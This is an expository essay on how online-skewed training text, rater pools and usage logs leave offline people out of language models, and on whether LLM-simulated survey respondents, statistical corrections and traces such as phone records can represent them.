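If all users cared about speed and human contact in the same proportion, their choices would reveal only a combined score, and the system could not tell how much of each an answer provided. The system can separate the two when users care about them in different proportions. Kang proves that if users differ in enough ways to reveal every feature that could change which answer is best for one of them, the system's total shortfall compared with always giving each user the best answer stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the worst-case shortfall grows at least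 logarithmically with the number of interactions, for every learning method in a broad class.

The proofs assume that each user has one best answer, better than the rest by a clear margin. In Kang's simulation of ten users and ten features, most mistakes came early. Results from real systems are mixed, and Kang cites a study in which models without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones or better.

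This theorem covers a fixed set of users who all give feedback, and its condition concerns only features that affect their choices. The condition could hold among people who are online and still guarantee nothing for anyone else. If nobody online cares about talking to a clerk, the system can serve these users just as well without learning which answers offer that option.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does consider users the system has not met. It gives a limit on the error that depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of examples from each, n. Two kinds of variation contribute to the error, which behaves roughly like

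$$\frac{\text{variation within each rater}}{mn} + \frac{\text{variation between raters}}{m}$$

Collecting more judgements from the same raters reduces only the error that comes from variation within raters. Suppose the variance within raters is 4 and the variance between them is 1. If a hundred raters each judge a hundred pairs of answers, the variance of the estimate is 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104. If ten thousand raters judge one pair each, it is 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005. When the total number of judgements is fixed, it is better to ask as many people as possible.

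But the raters must be a random sample of the people the system will serve. Ten thousand raters from an online platform would tell it only about people who use such platforms. The system might have learned all the right features from other people, but if a man has never been online, it would have no record of his choices to show how much he cares about each feature. It would have to estimate his λ's from those of recorded people who resemble him, which relies on the same assumption as post-stratification.

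## How training text and user feedback carry the gaps into language models

Developers train a language model first on an enormous amount of text and then on people's judgments of its answers. Some researchers also add records of what people do. Different people supply the material at each stage, but nearly all of them are online.

### The languages of the training text

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of public web pages and gives the copies away. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, takes language shares from Common Crawl's statistics for August 2026. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8% of humanity, but only 0.0127% of the pages. Amharic has about 35 million, or 0.4% of humanity, and 0.0046% of the pages. If every language had pages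 in proportion to its speakers, there would be about 60 times as many in Gujarati and 90 times as many in Amharic. (The 1.7 billion in the title is less reliable, since Keenable found speaker counts for only seven of the 122 languages it covers.)

English is the most common language on the web, used by 49.5% of websites in August 2026 according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Developers also filter crawled web text and mix it with other sources, which can raise English's share further. Meta reported in 2023 that about 90% of the text used to train its Llama 2 models was in English.

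Page counts somewhat overstate how many people are missing, because many Gujarati speakers write online in English or Hindi. The counts also miss most languages. The software that labels the pages can identify 160 languages, according to Common Crawl, while people speak roughly 7,000. It is even harder to work out which countries the text comes from. In a 2025 crawl, 55% of the addresses Common Crawl collected had general endings such as .com, which don't reveal where the author lives.

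Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that 67 volunteers have helped add over 4,700 non-English addresses to the list from which the crawler starts. Each address can lead to many more pages, but the crawler cannot reach stories that people only tell aloud or land registers that district offices keep only on paper.

### How models lose rare knowledge

Text that does reach the crawl may still have little effect on a model. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the reasons. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program adjusts the model after each error. A custom that appears in ten passages causes far fewer adjustments than one that appears in a million, and later adjustments for common material can overwrite them. The model can also do well by guessing. If a passage concerns someone from eighteenth-century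 France, "peasant" is a safe prediction whatever that person did. Badhe and colleagues add that models do worse on the history of communities whose records were digitised late or unevenly.

More knowledge can be lost when the model writes. Some systems choose each word only from the most likely candidates, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose mourners wear black in 96% of a model's training passages about funerals and white in the other 4%. "Black" alone passes the 95% threshold, so the system would never write that mourners wear white, even if the model had learned both percentages exactly.

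Myung and colleagues published BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, in 2024. It covers 16 countries and regions, with questions on topics such as food and holidays. Models did better on cultures with a larger presence online. On short-answer questions, scores for GPT-4, the best model at the time, differed by up to 57 points between cultures. For languages with little online text, such as Amharic, models answered better when asked in English.

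GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models know far more, so the gap has probably narrowed. But the tests that developers commonly quote would not show whether it has. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual answers. Only 362 concerned the Global South, and 117 of those, apparently all written by one contributor, asked when a Colombian town was founded. Adding questions about more countries would only partly solve the problem, because every question must have one answer that a written source can confirm, which rules out asking how families in a particular place settle a quarrel over land.

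### People who don't use chatbots

After training a model on text, developers collect judgments of its answers, often from paid online workers, and study logs of how customers use their products. People who don't use chatbots are largely missing from both. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 5% of the 500 Americans they recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, had never used a chatbot. They contrast this with Pew Research Center's finding, reported in June 2025, that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT.

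The figures aren't quite comparable, because the second covers every chatbot and not just ChatGPT. The 66% has probably also fallen, since the share of Americans who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. But suppose for simplicity that both figures describe chatbots in general, and that 60% of people who have used one would rather deal with a machine than a clerk, compared with 30% of everyone else. Support among the online workers would be

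$$0.95 \times 60\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 58.5\%$$

and support among all adults would be

$$0.34 \times 60\% + 0.66 \times 30\% = 40.2\%$$

A model that learned from the workers would have the majority view backwards.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people aged 20 to 67, from nine states, who rarely or never used chatbots. They also surveyed 230 people on Prolific, of whom 136 used chatbots once every couple of months at most and 94 used them at least a few times a week. People without a two-year degree were about a third as likely to be regular users as people with professional degrees or doctorates. Women were 30% less likely to be regular users than men, and rural people were 40% less likely than city dwellers.

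Each person in the survey picked the three tasks that mattered most to them. People who were not regular users were over four times as likely as regular users to pick physical tasks and 60% more likely to pick caring for people. Regular users more often picked writing and reading, creative work, or navigating technology.

The interviews give a better idea of what the missing tasks are like. One person struggled to find a time when pupils from two grades could meet. Another couldn't find a financial adviser who understood pensions. A third had given up a degree course, partly because of the computer work. Several wanted to try a chatbot but had nobody to show them how, so a developer would be wrong to read their absence from the logs as a lack of interest.

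Everyone in the study lived in the United States and spoke English, and the samples were small. The researchers recruited people through the internet, so even those who never used chatbots were more comfortable online than many Americans, let alone the 2 billion people who are offline. The comparison of tasks doesn't adjust for sex or education. Women may rank caregiving higher whether or not they use chatbots, in which case weighting the regular users by sex would correct part of the difference, but only if developers thought to ask about care.

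### What people want when they can use their own words

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, draws on a wider group of people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes PRISM's 1,500 participants as English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. An even split would give 20 people per country, but the two large national samples leave most countries with fewer. Even with a random sample of 20, an estimate of the share of a country's people who wanted something would typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

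Participants described in their own words how an AI system should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and every other value in fewer than a quarter. Even people who asked for truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Participants were also split on whether AI should seem human and how strict its guardrails should be. Many wanted one thing by default and another on request. A rater's choice between two answers captures none of this, so the ratings lack context even for the people they include.

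The percentages measure what came to participants' minds, since the answers averaged 40 words and half the participants finished the whole survey within 13 minutes. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want to be lied to. Sorting the answers also depended partly on judgment, and agreement between the two human coders had a kappa of 0.49.

Chat logs are even narrower. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a public collection gathered in 2023, largely from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. By the estimate they use, English is the language of only about 26% of internet users, but it made up 76.3% of the conversations. Chinese accounted for 19.4% of internet users and 1.8% of conversations. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in only one conversation.

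Some of the people writing in English must have had another first language, and the BLEnD results suggest why they might have preferred English. So the logs include more kinds of people than the language count suggests, but they don't show what those people would have asked in their first language. AI companies have newer and much larger logs, which may well be more varied.

### How the choice of raters changes a model

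Different groups of people can rate a model's answers differently. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did.

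The researchers then trained seven small models on ratings from one group at a time. On a 100-point scale, models trained on women's ratings produced answers 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' scores rated 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters' scores. These differences are modest, but only the raters changed, so they are good evidence that raters' views pass into models.

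The treatment of disagreement mattered more. At least two people had rated each answer, and they usually disagreed.

| What the researchers did with the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 points |
| Averaged them | 22.9 points |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| Used only the first person's rating | 14.6 points |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

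Keeping every rating more likely succeeded because it preserves a minority's objections than because it provides more training examples, since averaging leaves only one rating per answer and did almost as well. An average still moves a little when one person finds an answer offensive, whereas a majority vote discards that objection if most people disagree. Recruiting people from a missing group could therefore achieve little if developers then settle disagreements by majority vote.

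Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But groups of people seem to have different standards for emotional awareness, so a higher score for the models that learned from white raters doesn't show that Black users would find those models more emotionally aware.

### Learning from advertisements

Some researchers would rather skip raters and train models on behaviour directly, because companies already record it on a huge scale. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.5 million advertisements from a public library run by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The library shows how each advertisement's audience divided by age, gender and US state. The researchers divided these figures by each group's share of the census population, so that California wouldn't come first merely because it is large. They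 took the result as a measure of each group's interest.

They turned this into 50 million training exercises. In some, the model reads an advertisement and predicts which group it appealed to most. In others, it writes an advertisement for a given group, or rewrites one that did well with men so that it appeals to women. The exercises are meant to make the model learn what people care about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that pairs of regions with similar audience figures also gave similar answers to opinion surveys, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender.

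They then gave the models survey questions and compared the spread of each model's answers with the American public's, scoring a perfect match as 100. The training raised the scores of four Llama models by 1.2 to 4.6 points, although none of the exercises had asked about opinions.

It is less clear whose actions the models learned from. The paper's introduction refers to likes, comments and shares, but the audience figures record who was shown an advertisement, which depends on the advertiser's targeting and Meta's software as well as the viewer. If a company shows an advertisement for baby clothes only to young women, it will look from the record as if nobody else was interested.

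Dividing by the census population also creates an error. Suppose 90% of younger adults and 45% of older adults use Meta's platforms, and that users of all ages see an advertisement equally often. The calculation would make older adults look half as interested as younger ones. Older people who don't use these platforms are included in the population but can't appear in the audience, so the method counts them as uninterested.

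### Whose opinions models express

The first large test suggested that models that learn from a narrow group also express a narrow range of opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and compared their default answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The answers of models trained only on text were closest to those of people with lower incomes. Further training on human feedback moved models' answers towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One model with this further training gave more than 99% probability to answers approving of President Biden, as if almost no Americans disapproved. All the models represented widowed people and people aged 65 and over poorly.

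Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to international surveys. Their model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers.

These results fit the claim that models take on the values of the people who train them, but companies also write instructions for raters and decide which answers are unacceptable, and either could have caused the shift. The experiment with American and German raters is better evidence on this point, though it found much smaller effects.

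More recent measurements don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 21 leading models showed much less variety in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. Better recruitment of raters can therefore only help so much, because raters can't choose an answer that none of the models would write. In the comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, GPT-4o (2024) scored 83.3 for how well it matched American opinion, slightly below the 85.1 scored by the largest Llama 2 chat model, a much weaker system from the year before. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but their greater ability may not have made them more representative.

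### Whether broad training covers people who are absent

The main counterargument is that a model may learn enough from recorded people to understand the rest. People everywhere have much in common, and the training text includes descriptions of people who wrote none of it, by journalists, anthropologists and relatives who moved to the city. ALPHA offers some support. Its models learned only from advertisements aimed at Americans, yet their answers to international surveys also moved about one to three points closer to the public's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think this is because people online in the United States come from so many cultures.

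But a model can move closer to everybody's opinions just by becoming less certain, without learning about anyone. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would answer yes to a question, and a model is 99% certain to say yes. It is 39 points away from the first group and 69 points from the second. If further training of any kind makes it say yes half the time, it will be only 10 and 20 points away. Since feedback training can leave models far too certain, this might explain some of ALPHA's improvement. Comparing its models with one that spreads its answers evenly would help to test this.

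A stronger test would leave a group out of the training data. With the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, researchers could train one model on Americans alone and another on Germans alone, then ask new German raters which model they preferred. If they liked both equally, the American ratings would have been enough for them. That would be encouraging, but Germans and Americans on Prolific have far more in common with each other than with a farmer who has never been online.

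There is no substitute for asking the farmer directly. Interviewers could put unpublished questions to a random sample of offline people, in their own language, and researchers could compare the answers with a model's predictions. Those predictions should also be more accurate than simply assuming that offline people want the same things as online people of their age and region. If they aren't, the model's broad training has added nothing to the ordinary method of weighting online people's answers by age and region.

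## Using language models to stand in for missing people

Interviewing offline farmers is slow and expensive, so some researchers use simulated respondents instead. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer a survey as a described person or group would. If simulated respondents were accurate, a government could learn in an afternoon what its unrecorded citizens want from public offices.

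### Three ways to make a simulated respondent

The simplest way to use a language model as a stand-in is to describe someone in the prompt, for example a woman of 64 who left school at twelve and farms in the north, and ask the model to answer as she would. Argyle and colleagues made this method popular in 2023 by giving GPT-3 the backstories of real American survey respondents. The model's answers were distributed much like the respondents' own, but *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out that Argyle and colleagues did not test whether the model answered correctly for any particular person.

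Giving the model a longer description of a person can help. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a model. The model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers when asked again. This method doesn't help with people who haven't been interviewed.

The second way is to fine-tune a model on real survey results until it predicts how different groups answer. The third is to combine many invented characters. Researchers have the model answer as each character, then look for weights that make the combined answers match a real survey:

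$$\text{share choosing option } k \approx \sum_j w_j\, d_{jk}$$

Here d is 1 if character j chooses option k and 0 otherwise, and w is the character's weight, which stays the same for every question. The characters don't have to resemble real people, as long as the mixture gives the right answers.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a country has four groups of equal size, and two simulations estimate how many people in each group favour replacing the public offices with an online service.

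| Group | Real support | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 80% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Young, rural | 60% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Old, urban | 50% | 52.5% | 80% |
| Old, rural | 20% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Average | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Simulations A and B both get the average right. Simulation A gives every group the same answer, while simulation B has the right amount of disagreement but assigns the views to the wrong people. A government using either would be wrong about what old rural people want.

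da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, score these features separately. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error across groups, so A scores 0.825. A second score compares the typical difference between two groups in the simulation with the typical difference in the survey. B gets full marks for this and A gets zero. The third score, structure, asks whether the pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the simulation. It is a rank correlation, with negative values counted as zero, and B scores zero. The overall score is the cube root of the product of all three, so a simulation that fails completely on one of them scores zero overall.

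Structure depends only on the size of the differences, so a simulation that swapped the views of young and old people could still score well on it. A fair test should therefore check the direction of each difference as well. It should also check whether simulated people's views on different questions are linked as they are in real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that neither describing a person in the prompt nor fine-tuning reproduced these links in the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of many countries.

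The test also needs questions that were not in the model's training data, which may include a survey's published results. And it needs a simple method for comparison, such as predicting the national average for everyone. If that works just as well, we have learned nothing about the groups from the simulation.

### Where simulation has worked

The broadest encouraging result comes from *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). The study used a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, which asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change and how many others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was only 43%. The study tested how well four language models could predict the average guess in each country.

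The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by 4.6 percentage points, about the same as an ordinary regression at 4.8. The other three were off by 7 to 15 points. All four were older or smaller than the best models available today, so newer ones might do better.

The best model's accuracy depended partly on real survey answers. Given only a country's name, Claude was off by 7.6 points, and adding the share of people who had said they would give lowered the error to 5.4 points. When Powdthavee and Geiger attached the wrong country names to the data, the error hardly changed, which suggests that the models relied on the figures in the prompt rather than on memorised results for each country.

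Errors were larger in countries where fewer people use the internet. Internet use explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error (R²), depending on the model. That relationship is modest, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate offline people. The models also predicted only national averages, and these were averages of what people believe about others rather than what they want themselves.

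In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published results, each showing how one group in one of about 40 European countries answered one question. The model starts from the national result and predicts how far a group departs from it. In a test on 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, it got the direction right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model that assumes each group departs from the national result by its usual amount.

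The gain in accuracy was smaller. On 278 questions the model had not trained on, about 4.5% of the answers predicted for a group would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.1% for the statistical model and 5.6% for giving every group the national result. Nearly all these questions came from surveys that were in the model's training data in other forms. On less familiar questions, two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, were more accurate than Imam's. Imam, who founded the company that sells the model, doesn't disclose its sources, so nobody else can reproduce the result.

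In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) generated up to 300 characters for each of 14 American surveys. They weighted the characters using real answers to most of the questions, then tested the weighted mix on the rest. Its mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.026 for characters made with a simpler prompt. This means its estimate of the share of people choosing an answer was typically off by about 12 percentage points (the square root of 0.014) instead of 16. In one survey, giving all the characters equal weight more than doubled the squared error, so much of the success came from the real answers used to set the weights.

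The method worked about as well in Britain as in the United States but less well in Hong Kong, where the typical error was about 15 points. Once reweighted, characters made for the United States gave better results for Hong Kong than characters made for Hong Kong did, except on questions where the two populations differed most. Those are the questions that matter for learning about people unlike those in the training data.

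### Where simulation has failed

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports how 640 simulated Koreans answered eight policy questions, each with two possible positions. The researchers simulated them with GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, and balanced them by sex, age, education and region. All 640 took the same side on a question about work and family, on which real Koreans split 61% to 39%. On a question about housing, 98% of the simulated Koreans took one side, compared with 53% of real Koreans.

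The simulated shares differed from the real ones by 31 points on average, while guessing 50% for every question would have been off by only 9. Without any description of a person, the gap was 41 points, so the descriptions helped, but four basic traits helped as much as a full life story.

The simulation did not show which groups were more supportive either. In 110 comparisons between groups, it got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. It also made people within a group too similar. On the original questionnaire, two characters of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers nearly half the time, compared with less than a tenth of the time for two real people matched in the same way. Five other models had similar problems.

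Jang and colleagues still found an average gap of 31 points when they let the model choose answers at random according to its own probabilities. The gap therefore can't come only from always picking the likelier answer, which would make every character say yes if the model gave each a 61% chance of doing so. The probabilities themselves must have been too extreme, which fits other evidence that training on human feedback can leave models too certain.

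Asking a model what share of a group would give each answer seems to work better than asking it repeatedly for a single answer. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, using older models and three surveys. Asking for shares scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the real answers, while asking repeatedly scored about 64. Adding details such as age and sex to the prompt made little consistent difference to either score.

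This may partly explain why Imam's results look so much better than the Korean ones. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of group differences right about 80% of the time in his test, but they were predicting shares and started from the national result. The Korean characters answered one at a time, with no real answers to guide them. A government that wants to know about people missing from all its surveys is in a position closer to the Korean case.

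da Silva and colleagues also found that group differences were the main problem. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on four World Values Survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. There were up to 687 groups from five countries. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median score was 0.83 for accuracy but only 0.06 for structure. Giving every group the average answer, like Simulation A, was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 cases.

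That comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the average was calculated from real answers that they didn't have. But knowing the average would not raise the low structure scores. Fine-tuning on survey results from Mexico moved the models closer to the average Mexican answer but did not make them better at showing how Mexicans differ from one another. Most of the models were fairly small and all the prompts were in English, so a large model prompted in Spanish might do better.

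The same four questions come from Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* They found that models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied too little, and that the bias changed unpredictably between topics. If a model's answers were always biased towards the views of educated city dwellers, researchers could measure the bias once and subtract it, much as Chooi used one election to correct a poll about another. But a model might overstate support for online banking by 10 points and understate support for online public offices by 20.

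Fine-tuning on real answers can still greatly improve a model's predictions. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on surveys from China and the United States in *AlignSurvey*. On a Chinese household survey, GPT-4o predicted about 53% of individual answers correctly, while three much smaller models reached 65% to 67% after training on other answers from the same surveys. In a separate test of attitudes, training improved results most for rural people, people aged 76 and over and people on low incomes.

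The result is promising because online records tend to miss these groups. But the attitudes came from 161 interviews, so there must have been few people over 75. And Lin and colleagues could improve the predictions for these groups only because somebody had already interviewed their members.

### The people hardest to check

Researchers can check a simulation only by comparing it with real answers. A government would most like to simulate people who have never given any, so those simulations are the hardest to test.

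Online people in two countries could hold identical views about the public offices while offline people differ, with 30% favouring the online service in one country and 55% in the other. A simulation that learned only from what online people said about themselves would give the same estimate for offline people in both countries. That estimate would be wrong by 12.5 points or more in at least one country, and no test on online people could show which.

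A model also trained on newspaper reports of pensioners queuing for a clerk might do better, but journalists may write mostly about the pensioners who complain. Without answers from offline people, nobody could tell whether the model's conclusion was right. Agreement with another model would be weak evidence, because both were probably trained on much the same text.

The problem is less severe for offline people whom interviewers already reach. Researchers could take a face-to-face survey, hide the answers of everyone who is offline, and see how well a model predicts those answers. If it did well in twenty countries, that would be some reason to trust it in a twenty-first. But people in that country might not have been surveyed because of a war or because they are nomads, and these circumstances could also affect what they want. Trusting the model there means assuming that people who haven't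 been interviewed resemble those who have, and weighting relies on the same assumption.

Tests that recruit people online can miss a model's errors about people who are offline. Lin and colleagues, for example, collected 1,679 of their questionnaires through an online platform. A model could predict the answers of the rural people in that sample very well and still be wrong about their offline neighbours.

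### Extending a small sample

The best reply from defenders of simulation is that it should add to real answers instead of replacing them. Powdthavee and Geiger suggest using models for provisional estimates in poorly surveyed countries and sending interviewers where the estimates are most uncertain. Researchers can also combine the two sources mathematically. They simulate the answers of all offline people, interview a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the simulation:

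$$\text{estimate} = \bar m_{\text{all}} + (\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar m_{\text{sample}})$$

Here m is a simulated answer, y is a real one, and bars indicate averages. Suppose the simulation puts support for the online service at 50% among all offline people and 48% among the 200 in the sample. If 30% of those 200 actually favour it, the estimate is 50 + (30 − 48) = 32%. The simulated figure was far too high, but the correction removes most of the error. Survey statisticians have long used estimates of this kind, and Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed a general version for machine learning called prediction-powered inference.

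With a random sample in which everyone answers, this estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is. A good simulation makes it more precise. If r is the correlation between people's simulated and real answers, and the researchers give the simulation the best possible weight, a sample of n people is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people. For a sample of 200:

| Correlation between simulated and real answers | Equivalent sample without simulation |
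|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A simulation has to predict individuals very well before it can replace many interviews. With a correlation of 0.3, it saves the cost of visiting 20 people. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had three models answer 16 questions on behalf of 100 real people from the World Values Survey, and they did only slightly better than chance. Newer models may be better, but they would still have little information to use if a government knows only someone's age, sex and region. Simulations based on two-hour interviews could achieve a higher correlation, but someone would first have to interview every person being simulated.

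A less demanding approach is to correct the simulation using real answers to other questions. Kambhatla and colleagues used a simple regression to measure how models' estimates tend to differ from real answers, for example by being too extreme. The correction increased similarity to the real answers by an average of 16%, and between one and ten real examples could be enough. This is compatible with Boelaert and colleagues' findings, because models can be too certain on every topic even if they lean in a different direction on each. But the correction made the estimates worse for some groups, and without real answers from a missing group, researchers can't tell whether it would do the same there.

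Imam's proposal for unfamiliar surveys is more cautious. It uses half of a survey's questions to learn when the model's adjustments help, and otherwise uses the published national figure. In a test with an earlier version of the model, this rule kept the improvement on opinion surveys and did not worsen the estimates on a transport survey where the adjustments didn't help. It still needs real answers from each new survey, and the national figure may itself leave out offline people.

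To test a combined method for the public offices, researchers could register the simulation's predictions before a government asks 400 randomly chosen offline people unpublished questions. The researchers would then use the answers from 200 of them to correct the simulation and the answers from the other 200 to score it. Imam registered his forecast for a planned metro closure in a similar way, by recording a digital fingerprint of it so that he can't change it once the results are in.

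The corrected simulation should come closer to the second 200 answers than two simpler estimates do, one from the first 200 answers alone and one that combines them with an ordinary regression on age and region. The government could not test this with a single question, because a simulation with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the typical error of about 3 points by less than 0.2 points. It would have to repeat the comparison over many questions and report the results for each group separately, so that better predictions for offline people in towns did not hide worse ones for herders.

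## What phone records, satellite images and surroundings reveal about unrecorded people

People who have never answered a survey still leave traces. They arrange their homes and fields, and even a basic phone produces a record whenever its owner makes a call or sends money. If a system could learn from such traces what people want, it would depend much less on finding and interviewing them.

### Evidence in the state of a room

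Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of the place is evidence of what they want. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but the vase is easy to break and still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

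The robot doesn't know how Alice has spent her time, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to what it sees:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts } \tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Here s₀ is the present state of the room, θ is a possible reward function for Alice, and τ is a sequence of her past actions and their results. The robot finds the probability of a sequence by multiplying the chance of its starting point, the chance that Alice would choose each action if θ were her reward function (from the softmax model), and the chance that each action would have the result it did. It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely.

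Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. The shortest route goes through the vase and is worth 1 point more to her than either of two detours, one over a carpet and one over bare floor. If she doesn't care about vases, the softmax model with β = 1 gives each detour a probability of 21%, so the vase stays intact with probability 42%. If breaking it would lose her 4 points, it stays intact with probability 98%. An intact vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 2.3. If she has crossed the room ten times, it multiplies them by about 4,000. The robot learns almost nothing about whether she cares about carpets, because the room looks the same whichever detour she took.

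The robot needs a model of how the world changes by itself. If vases mended themselves overnight, an intact vase would not be evidence that people had been careful with it. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that runs around a track. Their robot had a model in which the train moves on its own, so it did not infer that Alice wanted the train to be in any particular place. A simpler robot, designed to keep everything as it had found it, broke the train to stop it moving.

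Alice must also have had the chance to arrange things differently. In another test, the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so the robot learned almost nothing about it and walked straight through it. People can also want things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

What a robot infers from someone's surroundings also depends on how long it assumes the person has been there. In a test with apple trees, two apples in a basket suggested that Alice wanted apples. But a robot that assumed she had been there for 100 steps would infer that she hardly cared about them, since she could have picked many more. That inference could be wrong, because she might have wanted apples but spent most of those steps looking after her mother.

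### From small grids to simulated robots

Shah and colleagues worked with small grids, where a computer can consider every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots, which have too many possible pasts to list. They trained models to guess what the robot had just done and where it had been, then used these models to work backwards from the present and produce a sample of plausible pasts.

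The method received snapshots of a simulated cheetah that was already running well and had to infer what the cheetah was trying to do. The cheetah it trained from a single snapshot scored about 35% as much as one trained on the true reward function, and this rose to 52% with ten snapshots. The trained cheetah also learned to balance on its front leg from one snapshot, though it sometimes fell over. But for running backwards, a much simpler method that rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot reached 93%, compared with 43% for the full method.

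The models could be run backwards reliably for only about ten steps, and training them required a simulator of the cheetah's world. Lindner and colleagues also assume that one person produced the present state, and expect places shaped by many people to require new methods. Landlords, relatives and previous tenants all shape a real house over many years.

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, found that an agent's internal activations in a small grid world helped predict whether a simulated human was satisfied. None of these experiments inferred what a real household wanted.

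An example from Lindner and colleagues shows why real households would be harder to learn from. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot can't easily tell how clean he would like it to be. Inferring what poor people want from their homes would probably be harder still, because poverty restricts people much more than a busy week does.

### Phone records in Rwanda

Studies of real people have mostly used traces to estimate poverty. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) used records from Rwanda's largest mobile network, which show who called or texted whom, when and from roughly where, but not what they said. The researchers phoned 856 subscribers, asked about their housing and possessions, and combined the answers into a wealth index. With the subscribers' consent, they matched the answers to the phone records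 and trained a model to predict wealth from patterns such as how far people travelled and how many contacts they had.

The model's predictions for people outside its training data had a correlation of 0.68 with their actual wealth, so they explained a little under half of the variation. The researchers then applied the model to 1.5 million other subscribers and averaged the results by district. These averages had a higher correlation, about 0.92, with a Demographic and Health Survey of 12,792 households, because errors about individuals largely cancel in an average. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks. A typical national household survey costs over $1 million and takes at least a year.

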